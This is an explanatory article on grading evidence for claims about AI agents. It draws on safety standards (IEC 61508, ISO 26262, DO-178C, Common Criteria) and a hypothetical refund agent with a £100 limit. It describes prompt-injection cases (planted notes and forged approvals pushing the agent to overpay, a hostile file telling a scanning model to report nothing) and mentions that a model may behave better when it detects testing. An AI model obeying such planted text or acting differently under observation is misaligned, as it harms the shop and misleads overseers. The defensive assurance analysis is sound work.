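# Assurance levels for claims about how an AI agent behaves

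## What does it mean to grade the evidence for a claim about an AI agent?

An assurance level is a grade for how strongly someone has checked a claim about a system. It is separate from the system's test score, since a system can score well on a weak test. Computer security has long had such grades in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products. It has seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and a higher level means a more rigorous evaluation, regardless of which security functions the maker claims for the product. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed comparable grades for AI agents, which are harder to check, partly because an agent may act differently each time it runs.

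An AI agent is a language model in a control loop that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software picks requests out of that text ("look up order 4471"), performs them and returns the results to the model, which continues until it stops or hits a limit. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed maturity model for agents, lists what the loop adds to a language model: planning, tool calls, memory, effects on an environment and a decision about when to stop. Naik, Poudel and colleagues argue that correctness then becomes a property of the whole system and its sequence of steps. For example, an agent may pay the wrong customer and still end with a polite and accurate message.

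### Scenarios and runs

A scenario is one defined test situation, such as a customer who wants a £140 refund for a broken kettle and pastes in a message supposedly from the shop's manager. A run is one execution of the agent from start to stop. A tester can run the same scenario once or a thousand times.

The runs may differ, because language models usually choose each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which repeated runs varied substantially even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. In an agent the differences can grow, because the output of each step becomes the input of the next. One run of the kettle scenario might begin with the agent checking the refund rules. Another might begin with an apology and a promise of the full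 amount, and that promise is then part of the agent's input when it decides what to pay. Memory from earlier conversations or a help page edited overnight can make runs differ further, though strictly they then no longer start from the same situation.

A stochastic agent can act differently in two runs from the same starting situation, so passing a scenario once is weak evidence that it will pass the next time.

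### Claim, evidence and argument

In assurance, a claim is a falsifiable statement about how an agent behaves under stated conditions. Richard and colleagues hold that justified confidence requires a claim, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from particular test conditions supports a claim about the system in use. Without evidence, there is no basis for confidence in a claim, and data collected without a claim to test may satisfy a process but tell nobody anything useful. They worry most about claims that have plenty of evidence but no sound argument connecting the two, because these look like assurance. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they concluded that the properties of agents weaken the argument without affecting the claims or the evidence. They inferred this mainly from published descriptions of methods and ran no tests of their own.

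Claims about AI systems other than agents also often lack an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, gives three questions for checking a claim: what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about "reasoning" in general. The benchmark may be good, but a high score on science questions is not enough to establish that a model can reason in general.

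The literature differs on how broad a claim can reasonably be. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, which is a very broad claim. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would reject "our agent is safe" before examining any logs, because it names no policy, period or record. The two positions are probably closer than they look, because Kapusta and colleagues support their broad claim with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by a body of evidence, and such an argument has to include narrower claims. Richard and colleagues likewise find no documented support for broad claims about agentic systems,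 though some narrow ones could be supported if the methods mature. Relying on narrow claims means that a person who asks whether an agent is safe will get answers to narrower questions.

### A refund agent with a £100 limit

Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service agent that reads messages, looks up orders and can call a refund tool. The operator claims that the agent never refunds more than £100 without a person's approval. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a similar imaginary agent to illustrate a proposed, so far unvalidated method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions.

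Nobody could test the operator's claim as it stands, partly because it doesn't specify which agent it concerns. Srivastava's unit is the configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, controls and operating context. The operator's claim would be trivially true of an agent with no refund tool, for example. In a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) add the accountable owner and the time at which the configuration was in force. They point out that a product with read-only credentials in a sandbox poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

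The claim also needs an operating domain, the conditions under which it should hold. Hsu and colleagues borrow the idea from automated driving, where the safe degree of automation depends on road and weather. For a financial agent, they include the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. For the refund agent, the domain might be English-language chats about orders placed with the UK shop and paid for in pounds. If the shop connects the agent to its telephone line, the old evidence may still be interesting, but the claim does not cover the phone calls.

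Most of the difficulty comes from the word "refunds". The operator has not defined it, so it is unclear whether two payments of £60 on one order, £120 in total, break the rule. It is also unclear whether a request that never leads to a payment counts, and in Srivastava's example the test results depend on the answer. In 3 of 20 imaginary scenarios, a note planted among the documents the agent reads leads it to call the refund tool for an amount above the threshold. The shop then adds a guard, a simpler, conventionally engineered component that checks or blocks what the AI component does. The planted notes still produce the forbidden calls, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. If a request counts as a violation, the system fails both before and after the guard is added, but if only a completed payment counts, the second test found no violations.

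"Approval" needs an equally careful definition. Zhao and colleagues analyse a claim similar to the refund claim, "a person approves every external email". In their hypothetical case, the agent's own chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the firm's policy required a prior grant from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment. No such grant existed, so the confirmation did not count. Hsu and colleagues are stricter about practice and would classify an agent as working without approval of each material action if logs show that people approve reflexively, whatever the software settings.

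Under Zhao and colleagues' general rule, the claimant must settle four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who wrote them, and the decision rule. With the configuration and domain added, the refund claim might look like this.

| What to fix | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One model version, one system prompt, one refund tool with its permissions, one version of the guard |
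| Operating domain | English-language chats with customers of the UK shop about orders in pounds |
| Actions and period | Every refund that the agent pays while this configuration is in service |
| Approval | A named employee approves the order and the exact amount in the payment system before the money leaves |
| Violation | Completed refunds on one order that total more than £100 without such approval |
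| Records and writers | The payment provider's ledger and the payment system's approval log; the agent can write to neither |
| Decision rule | One authenticated violation contradicts the claim |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the one the operator would like to publish. The email claim was narrowed in the same way. It no longer covers emails without attachments, and it now allows one approval for a whole batch.

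The last row of the table is asymmetric because, for Zhao and colleagues, a single exception established by the records contradicts a claim about every action, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every action within scope and that each one conformed. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable. It is also undecidable when an auditor has only the configuration, because a configuration can show what an agent could do, but the record of a run is needed to show what it did.

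The refund claim is in one respect harder to establish than the email claim. The rewritten email claim concerns a single past month, so a complete set of records could settle it. The operator's "never" also covers refunds that nobody has requested yet. Test runs and past payments, however many, are only a sample, so the argument has to show why the claim would also hold for those future refunds.

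### Three meanings of "level"

People who discuss the refund agent may use the word "level" for three different things. One is how dependable the limit has to be, a requirement that exists before anyone has built or tested anything. Functional-safety standards call this an integrity level and set it by the risk that a safety function must reduce. The SIL and ASIL ratings of industrial and automotive equipment are examples. A shop that could lose a few hundred pounds can accept a less dependable limit than a bank whose agent releases wire transfers.

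The level of performance is a result, such as the share of runs in which the agent kept to the limit. The assurance level is the grade for how strongly someone checked that result. (Hsu and colleagues also grade autonomy, in five tiers, which is a fourth scale again.)

Performance and assurance can differ widely, as two invented agents show. According to a page of documentation, Agent A has never paid an unapproved refund above £100, and its developer has demonstrated ten conversations without a problem. Agent B broke the same limit in 40 of 2,000 runs in a replica of the shop, where an outside laboratory chose the scenarios and read the payment ledger. Agent A has the better result, but the evidence for it is weak, while the evidence for B's failure rate of one run in fifty is strong.

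B's operator can no longer claim that B never breaks the limit, but knows roughly how often it does and in which scenarios. The operator can put a guard in front of the refund tool and have the laboratory repeat the test. The buyer of A does not even know whether A is better than B, because the demonstration is only weak evidence of a difference. If A broke the limit at exactly B's rate, and the ten conversations were independent and as hard as the laboratory's, A would still stay within the limit in all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

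Whether a scheme can represent B's position depends on how it treats bad results. Naik and colleagues rate how well an agent achieves each capability from 0 to 3 and separately record how the assessor knows it. A strong mechanism that exists only in a description gets the top rating of 3 with an evidence grade of E1, for documentary evidence. They cite the Common Criteria as a precedent for this separation, but their headline grade, a number of stripes, combines the two. Hsu and colleagues set safety floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that no average can outweigh, and issue no profile for an agent that fails one. If the refund limit were a floor, B would have no profile, and an outsider who saw only that could not tell B from an agent nobody had examined.

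### How someone tested, and who

Evidence about an agent falls into four grades, based on how it was obtained. Declared evidence is what the developer or operator says about the agent, including its documentation. Static evidence is what an examiner can establish from code, configuration and permissions without running the agent. Simulated evidence is behavior observed when the agent runs in an artificial environment, where its actions have no real effects. Field evidence is behavior observed when the agent works with real users, data and systems, in a trial or in service. For the refund limit, these could be the operator's statement of the limit, the refund tool's settings, test chats using a dummy payment system, and the ledger from a month of live operation.

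Who did the checking is a separate matter. Naik and colleagues take their terms from ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard for conformity assessment. The first party is the developer (here, the software company that built the agent), the second party is an adopter (the shop), and a third party is independent of both (the laboratory). If the shop had built its own agent, it would be both developer and adopter.

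Any party can produce any grade of evidence. A laboratory that only reads the documentation has done a third-party review of declared evidence. A developer who runs 2,000 simulated chats has first-party simulated evidence, which probably reveals more about the refund limit than the laboratory's review does, if the buyer can trust the developer's report.

Many schemes still combine the question of how a claim was checked with the question of who checked it. In the scheme by Hsu and colleagues, the institution that deploys the agent compiles its own documents and settings at the first level and tests the agent at the second. At the third level, an independent assessor runs those tests. Moving to the second level changes the method, while moving to the third changes only the tester, so the scheme has no level for an outsider who inspects the settings but runs no tests.

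Srivastava uses one scale for the independence of whoever produced the evidence and another for how well a control has been shown to work, and insists that the two measure different things. But they overlap at the top level of the second scale, which requires verification by an independent party. The independence scale is also finer than the three party types, because it separates the building team from another team in the same reporting line and from an independent function elsewhere in the organisation. Srivastava adds that independence does not make evidence correct. A laboratory that tests an agent only with polite customers will miss the forged message from the manager, just as the developer would.

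## What do the levels in safety standards measure?

Engineers assigned levels to safety and security systems decades before anyone proposed them for AI agents. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, DO-178C covers aircraft software, and the Common Criteria cover the security of IT products. Levels in the Common Criteria measure something different from those in the three safety standards.

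| Scheme | Levels, lowest to highest | Edition in force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Second edition, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A to ASIL D | Second edition, 2018 |
| DO-178C | E to A | Approved December 2011, on sale from January 2012 |
| Common Criteria | EAL1 to EAL7 | 2022 revision 1, adopted as ISO/IEC 15408:2022 |

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is close to replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. It has had the final draft of the new software part since 1 June 2026, and voting on the new general requirements closes on 13 November (IEC, 2026). The third edition should appear in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a notice from The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group.

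### From a risk to a safety integrity level

A safety function is a job that a system does to prevent a particular accident, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high. Under IEC 61508, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), a measure of how dependable the function must be. Engineers derive the level from the gap between the risk that the plant would pose without the function and the risk that is tolerable.

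Suppose the reactor would burst about once in 10 years without the automatic valve, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The valve has to make bursts 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most 1 in every 500 times the pressure climbs. That is a failure probability of 0.002, which falls in the band for SIL 2. Each time the required reduction in bursts grows by another factor of ten, the required SIL rises by roughly one level.

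Other safeguards reduce the gap. If a mechanical relief valve would independently prevent nine in ten of the bursts, the automatic valve only has to reduce the risk by a factor of 50, and SIL 1 is enough. If the remaining gap is larger than a factor of 100,000, SIL 4 is too weak, and the designers have to add safeguards of another kind. Chemical plants mostly use this method, called layer-of-protection analysis. Others use a matrix of likelihood and consequence categories.

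| SIL | Probability of failing when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | Hourly rate at the upper limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

The standard has two scales because some functions act rarely and others act often. Low demand means at most one demand a year, and high demand means anything more frequent. The scales roughly agree at the boundary. The upper limit of SIL 1 is one failure in ten demands on the low-demand scale and 10⁻⁵ failures per hour on the high-demand scale. A function that has to act once a year and fails one time in ten produces 0.1 failures in 8,760 hours, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

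Whether a function is low-demand or high-demand depends on how often it has to act, not on how busy the system around it is. An airbag controller runs whenever the car does, but it rarely has to fire the airbag. A shop wouldn't apply IEC 61508 to its refunds, but the same distinction applies to the guard in front of its refund tool. If the agent tries to overpay several times a week, the guard is a high-demand function, even though it lets nearly all payments through.

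A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, and it concerns only dangerous failures. If a valve closes when it should have stayed open, production stops but nobody gets hurt, so the SIL doesn't cover that failure. Common phrases such as "a SIL 3 heat exchanger" or "SIL 2 software" are therefore misuses of the term. A heat exchanger has no SIL until someone has specified which accident it is supposed to prevent and which of its failures would be dangerous.

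### Random failures and systematic faults

Once designers know the SIL they need, they must show that their design meets three requirements in IEC 61508. The calculated probability of a dangerous failure must lie within the band for that SIL, the design must have enough redundancy, and each device must have sufficient "systematic capability", a grade for the quality of its design and development. The lowest-graded device limits the whole function, so a function that relies on two devices graded 3 and one graded 2 can reach SIL 2 at most. People often confuse the required SIL with the achieved systematic capability, and IEC lists a clearer distinction between them among the changes in the third edition.

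The standard has separate tests because equipment fails in two ways. Random failures come from physical wear, such as a relay corroding or a sensor burning out. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but if 10,000 relays have been in service for years, engineers can estimate how often one fails. They can then calculate the failure rate of the whole circuit and lower it by adding a second relay.

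A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification or design that causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. Suppose the programmers of the refund guard made it check each payment against the £100 limit but forgot to make it add up the payments on an order. Two unapproved payments of £60 on the same order would then go through every time. A second copy of the guard behind the first would have the same fault and let the same payments through.

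Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic. IEC 61508 therefore applies the numbers in the table to hardware and lists of techniques to software. The draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a binding annex on how to select these techniques and another annex that relates them to the properties the software should have.

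The techniques are mostly ordinary good practice, applied strictly. Developers specify the software in a formal or semi-formal notation, divide it into modules that they can test separately, and hold documented code reviews. They choose a strongly typed language so that the compiler catches many errors before the program runs. Often they use only a restricted subset of the language, such as MISRA C for C. They limit recursion, pointers and interrupts, and test at several stages. The requirements get stricter as the SIL rises. For the third edition, IEC has added requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change.

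None of this work yields a failure rate for the software. Engineers calculate whether a system falls within the numerical band labelled "SIL 3", but they satisfy the list of techniques with the same label by following its instructions.

### Components "proven in use"

A component can also qualify as "proven in use" if its supplier successfully argues from field evidence that it has run for long enough with few enough dangerous failures. The supplier then doesn't have to show that the developers followed the prescribed process, which is normally done mainly through documents, reviews and tests. ISO 26262 has a similar provision for vehicle parts with a service history.

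The record is stronger evidence the more closely the earlier service resembles the new use. Suppose a payment guard has worked without trouble for five years in shops where human clerks issue the refunds. The clerks know the limit and rarely exceed it, so the guard has hardly ever had to block anything. If a shop uses the same guard to check refunds from an agent that reads forged notes from customers, the guard may receive forbidden requests every day, some in forms that no clerk would have tried.

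The five years would also be weak evidence if nobody had recorded the failures, or if the supplier had changed the software every month, because the record would then cover many different versions. The annex on this route is among the parts under revision, and IEC (2026) promises new wording, explanations and examples.

### Classifying one hazard in a car

ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. Carmakers assign them by giving three ratings to each hazardous event, meaning a malfunction combined with a driving situation. They don't estimate a failure probability.

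Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or may be). Exposure, from E0 to E4, rates how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone. Controllability, from C0 to C3, rates how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury. An event rated zero on any of the three gets no ASIL.

Suppose both headlights go out on an unlit road at night. The car may leave the road and kill someone, so severity is S3. Many people drive on unlit roads at night, though most driving happens elsewhere, so a carmaker might rate exposure as E3, medium probability. Most drivers could brake and stop in time, so controllability is C2. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) includes the full table of combinations, in which S3, E3 and C2 give ASIL B.

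In the table, the three digits add up to 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A. Any lower sum is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means the carmaker's normal quality procedures are enough. Of the 36 combinations, 18 fall under QM and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, reaches ASIL D. Lohn's examples of ASIL D include inadvertent airbag deployment and some failures in which the car steers itself.

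The ASIL depends on the driver as well as the equipment. If the car drives itself while the person behind the wheel reads, perhaps nobody will react when the headlights fail. Controllability then changes from C2 to C3, and the same headlights need ASIL C. Lohn expects automation to move some systems to higher levels for the same reason.

The carmaker next writes a safety goal for the event, for example that the car must not lose both headlights at once. The goal and the technical requirements that follow from it inherit the event's ASIL. Engineers may divide a requirement between redundant parts and develop each part to a lower level. Two headlights developed to ASIL A can together satisfy ASIL B if they are sufficiently independent. The division isn't valid if the headlights share a fuse.

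All three ratings are judgements. Another carmaker could rate the exposure to unlit roads as E2 or E4, and the headlights would then be rated ASIL A or C. The standard's definitions allow such differences, and the engineering society SAE has published separate guidance to narrow them.

An ASIL is also hard to translate into a SIL. ISO 26262 contains no conversion between the two. Lohn places ASIL D beside SIL 4, at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, while commercial publications usually place ASIL D beside SIL 3. Lohn offers the figures only as a rough guide for AI designers and warns that treating the levels as simple failure rates does the standards a disservice.

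### Why aircraft software has objectives and no failure probability

DO-178C is the main document aviation authorities use to approve software in commercial aircraft. The US authority, the FAA, recognises it as one acceptable way to show that software meets the regulations. Its levels are also based on harm. Engineers work out how a failure would affect the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, and they assign the software a level based on the worst effect it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developers must satisfy.

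| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much higher workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
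| E | None | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that someone other than the author of an item, such as a requirement or a piece of code, must verify it. That person may work for the same company, so this is normally first-party checking. The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C, by 36. Level A differs from level B mainly in who does the checking, because it has only two more objectives, but 12 more of its objectives need independence.

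The test coverage objectives show how the work grows with each level. Suppose the refund guard has one rule, which blocks any payment above £100 that nobody has approved. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, and a single unapproved payment of £140 could be enough. At level B, every decision must also take both outcomes, so the testers add a £40 payment that goes through. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they add an approved payment of £140, which differs from the first test only in the approval.

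The guard passes all three tests, but two unapproved payments of £60 on one order still go through. Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests exercise, so it does not reveal that the faulty guard has no code for adding up payments. DO-178C also requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace the code back to a requirement. Tracing would reveal a requirement that nobody had implemented, but it would not reveal this fault if the requirement mentioned only single payments.

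No amount of this work gives the software a failure probability. Aviation's numerical targets apply to failures of aircraft functions, and Lohn puts the target for level A at about one failure in a billion hours. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the hardware behind a function from the failure rates of its parts, but for the software they show instead that they have met the objectives.

According to DO-178C, this is because nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. Methods exist for predicting software reliability from measures such as the rate at which testers find defects, but the committee that wrote DO-178C had no confidence in their results. Lohn finds a similar position in the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which rules out basing the failure probability of a software function on historical data.

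The difficulty is partly that a systematic fault has no failure rate of its own. The same faulty guard fails once a year if customers rarely receive two refunds on one order, and several times a day if the shop often refunds items separately. To predict the rate, an engineer would need to know both the fault and how often its trigger occurs, but would fix the fault once they knew about it.

### Common Criteria: how hard did someone look?

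The seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL) of the Common Criteria do not measure the harm a failure would cause. The maker of a product writes a security target, which lists the security functions the product is supposed to have. An accredited commercial laboratory evaluates the product against that list, and a national body issues the certificate.

At EAL1, the laboratory examines the product as a customer would receive it, tests it against a specification and reads the user guidance, all without needing the developer's help. At EAL2, the developer hands over design information and test results. EAL3 adds a thorough investigation of how the developer built the product. EAL4 is probably the highest level a developer can afford for an existing product. Evaluators have certified several versions of Windows at that level.

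At EAL5 and above, developers usually have to plan for the evaluation from the start and use specialist security engineering. Many smart cards have reached EAL5. EAL7 involves extensive formal analysis, which in practice limits it to products with a narrow function, such as devices that let data pass in only one direction. Evaluation is also expensive. In the 1990s, vendors reported spending $1 million to $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4.

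Raising the EAL doesn't add to the list of security functions being evaluated. Suppose one supplier sells a payment guard certified at EAL4, but its security target covers only the encryption of its logs. Another supplier's guard is certified at EAL2, and its security target includes the £100 limit. The shop that wants to enforce the limit should prefer the second guard, because the laboratory that examined the first one more rigorously never looked at the limit. If both security targets had included the limit, the EAL4 certificate would be better evidence that the guard enforces it.

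Even then, there is little or no published evidence that products with a higher EAL provide their security functions more reliably. It still seems reasonable to expect that they do, since specialists have examined them more closely.

### Harm first or checking first

SIL, ASIL and the DO-178C levels are based on the harm that a failure would do, and they require more work when that harm is greater. An EAL grades the checking itself. For example, suppose a bank buys the shop's refund guard and uses it to limit wire transfers. The bank needs a far more dependable limit, although the code is the same. If the guard had an EAL4 certificate in the shop, it still has one in the bank, as long as the bank runs the version and configuration that the laboratory evaluated. The certificate always refers to a completed evaluation, whereas a carmaker can assign ASIL B to headlights that nobody has designed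 yet.

The two kinds of level overlap in practice. Much of the work that DO-178C prescribes is verification, so when a supplier calls its software "level A", a buyer learns both how severe the possible harm is and how much checking the developers had to do. The Common Criteria recommend higher EALs for products that protect valuable assets, but this only helps a buyer choose a level, and the EAL itself doesn't record what is at stake.

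You also can't tell from an integrity level who did the checking. Outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL certify products against IEC 61508, but a company may also certify its own. According to IEC, the third edition will introduce requirements on how independent functional safety assessors must be. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, already requires that different people write, test and verify the software, that the validator report to a different manager, and that the assessor belong to a different organisational unit.

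### Does the prescribed work deliver the failure rate?

Critics of SILs have long objected that nobody has shown that the prescribed techniques produce the stated failure rate. A supplier may argue that a system is SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process. This argument is circular, because it treats the label on the process as evidence of how often the system fails.

If the software has a fault, the actual failure rate can be much higher than the published number, because even a correct calculation covers only random hardware failures. Suppose the refund guard's hardware has a calculated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the band for SIL 2. Suppose also that once a week a software fault lets a customer get two unapproved refunds of £60 on one order. That is one failure in 168 hours, or about 6 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is about 12,000 times the calculated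 rate.

Direct evidence on the question would be hard to collect. At the upper limit of SIL 3, a fleet of 1,000 devices running day and night would average fewer than one dangerous failure a year. A researcher would need records from many such fleets, with software developed to different levels but used in similar conditions, and would have to separate software failures from hardware failures. Testing in advance is no easier, because measuring rates this low takes a very large number of tests.

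Defenders reply that the levels for software were never meant as failure rates. This is a good answer for DO-178C, which states that it does not give software a failure probability. It is weaker for IEC 61508, which defines SILs by failure bands. A safety function that depends on software must still meet one of those bands, and the function's failure rate is unknown if the software's contribution to it is unknown.

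The defenders also argue that a better process should lead to better code, which should fail less often. This is plausible for most of the techniques, because a second reader or an additional test will find some mistakes that the author missed. The argument supports the claim that SIL 3 software is probably more dependable than the same team's SIL 1 software would have been, but it gives no reason to think the difference is a factor of 100, as the bands would suggest.

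Lohn, who surveyed certification for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars, medicines and weapons, makes a more practical case for the standards. The certifying bodies know that their standards are far from perfect and have paid for studies to find something better, but the existing approaches seem to hold up well against the proposed alternatives. This is a reason to keep using the standards, but the link between process and failure rate remains just as uncertain.

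If assessors accept only evidence that the developers followed the prescribed process, they may also exclude a design whose developers could show in some other way that it is safe. The "proven in use" route relaxes this requirement for components with a long and relevant record, but a new component has no such record.

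## What can declared, static, simulated and field evidence each show?

A shop that wants to use a new refund agent has no service record for it, so it has to decide which other evidence to accept. The examiner sees more of the working agent with each step from declared to static, simulated and field evidence, but a later grade is not necessarily stronger evidence for a given claim. For example, an hour reading the payment system's code may show more about whether the refund limit holds than a month of live use.

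### Declared evidence: what the supplier says

Declared evidence takes little effort to produce. The developer publishes documentation, answers a buyer's questionnaire or describes its tests. For example, a product page might state that a refund agent never pays more than £100 without approval.

The statement shows what the developer promised, which matters if the shop later wants its money back. An examiner can also use it to find out what the limit was supposed to mean. If the code checks each payment separately, the examiner needs the written requirement to know whether the shop wanted that or a programmer forgot to add up the payments on an order.

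But the statement doesn't show whether the agent keeps to the limit. It may be false, or it may describe an earlier version or a feature that the developer only plans to build. *RAIL* (2026), an automatic classifier that rates the maturity of AI systems from written descriptions, has several rules to avoid overrating systems. It ignores ambitions and doesn't credit a system with the maturity of a pretrained model inside it. When a description could fit two neighbouring levels, it assigns the lower one.

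These rules can't detect a lie. If a developer writes that the agent has processed 50,000 refunds in monitored service, the classifier can confirm that the text contains this statement, but it has no access to the service. A report of field evidence or a developer's summary of its own simulations is only a declaration to a reader who can't see the underlying records.

### Static evidence: where is the limit?

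How much an examiner can settle by reading the agent's prompt, code, settings and permissions depends on where the shop has put the limit.

Suppose the payment system enforces the £100 limit. Before each refund, the system adds the new payment to the earlier refunds on the order. If the total exceeds £100, it looks for an employee's approval in a table that the agent can't write to, and rejects the payment if there is none. The examiner can follow all of this logic. The language model plays no part in the decision, so the conclusion holds for any message a customer might send, including forgeries nobody has invented yet, whereas thousands of test chats could cover only some of those messages.

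If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, the examiner can confirm that the sentence is there but can't tell from it whether the model will obey in a particular conversation. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) call such instructions probabilistic because a model may ignore them under attack or in unusual cases. Naik and colleagues rate a safeguard that exists only in the prompt at most 1 out of 3.

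By reading the tool settings, the shop could still learn how much harm the agent could do. If the refund tool accepts any amount, the agent could pay out £5,000, whatever its prompt says. In the email case described by Zhao and colleagues, the tool settings let the agent write to any domain, although its task involved a single outside lawyer. Those permissions were too broad even if the agent never misused them.

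Static evidence has gaps even when the payment system enforces the limit. If two £60 refunds on one order arrived at the same instant, each check would find no earlier refund and both payments would go through. An examiner who follows one payment at a time through the code can easily miss this. The agent might also have another way to give money away, such as a tool that issues store credit, and the examiner may not have received its code.

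The code an examiner reviews may also differ from the code in service. A framework may offer a safeguard that the operator never switched on, and Naik and colleagues also give little credit for such safeguards. A dishonest supplier can submit a copy with the problems removed. The examiner therefore must be able to match the copy to the running system, for example by comparing cryptographic hashes of the files.

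Automated code scanners also make mistakes. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a security scanner with 1,443 rules for known vulnerabilities. Of these, 1,356 infer a flaw from the software's version number, and 87 infer it from the software's presence alone. If the scanner can't read the version, it reports the flaw anyway, so some of its findings are guesses. A language model checks the code for flaws that no fixed rule can describe. A hostile file could contain instructions for that model to report nothing, so the scanner treats everything it reads as untrusted.

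### Simulated evidence: staging the dangerous cases

To produce simulated evidence, a tester connects the agent to a copy of the shop with invented orders, scripted customers and a payment system that moves no money. The tester then runs each scenario as many times as needed and counts the runs that end in a forbidden payment.

The main advantage of simulation is that the tester can stage rare and dangerous cases. Suppose a customer pastes in a forged approval in one chat out of 10,000. A shop with 200 chats a day would see a forgery about every 50 days, and each successful one would cost it money. In a simulation, the tester can send the forgery 1,000 times, vary its wording, or run the same scenario with and without the guard.

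A simulation covers only the scenarios that somebody included, and it may miss faults even in those. Tuan and Sanyal tested this by planting 25 faults, such as a wrong legal threshold, in the prompts of agents for finance, insurance and health care. A language model used four methods to write test suites of 30 scenarios each. On average, the suites contained scenarios that should have caught 55% to 64% of the faults, depending on the method, but running them caught only 40% to 57%.

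The method with the best coverage tested only 48% of 125 regulatory requirements, while Tuan and Sanyal propose requiring 95% for a certificate. A language model made all these judgements, and nobody has yet calibrated it against human experts. Still, if test suites miss this many planted faults, an agent that passes one may well have other undetected faults.

The simulated shop may also leave out faults that occur in the real one. A dummy payment system may answer every request immediately, whereas the real one sometimes pays the customer but fails to send a confirmation. An agent that treats the missing confirmation as a failed payment will try again and pay the customer twice. The simulation will not reveal this fault unless the tester includes missing confirmations. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in real use.

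An operator can get a good result by leaving out the scenarios that the agent failed, repeating the test until the agent passes, or adjusting the prompt to suit scenarios the operator already knows. A buyer can make this harder by having someone else choose the scenarios and asking for the records of every run.

### The agent's word and the payment ledger

A tester also needs a way to tell what happened in each run. For agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, distinguish attested from asserted evidence. Attested evidence is an observation of the state the agent left behind, such as a saved file, a database query or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed, such as its message that it has finished. Under their rules, a checker can use asserted evidence to decide where to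 look but can't establish success from it alone.

The refund agent's message "I have refunded £40" is an assertion. Its request to the refund tool shows only what it tried to do. The payment ledger shows what it did, which may be to refund £40, £140 or nothing. The tester must also read the right part of the ledger, because a pending payment isn't yet a completed refund.

Sun and colleagues compared their checker with a simpler judge, a language model that was given only the observations from each run. In three test environments, the judge passed between 15% and 28% of the tasks that the agent had failed. The checker used the same model but could also inspect files and databases. In two of the environments, it passed 8% of the failed tasks compared with the judge's 15%, and 14% compared with 28%. Part of this improvement arose because the checker gave no verdict on about a fifth of the tasks,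 and the researchers counted those as failures.

An agent's message can be a mere assertion or direct evidence, depending on the claim. If the operator claimed that the agent never promises a customer more than £100, the transcript would be direct evidence, because the agent would make any such promise in a message. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a proposed vocabulary for evaluating agents, accepts part of an agent's answer as evidence, alongside tool receipts, changes of state and human sign-offs. It separates evidence from proof, because a genuine record can still fail to prove a claim. For example, a forged note in the transcript shows that the attack reached the refund agent, but the tester needs the ledger to see whether the agent paid.

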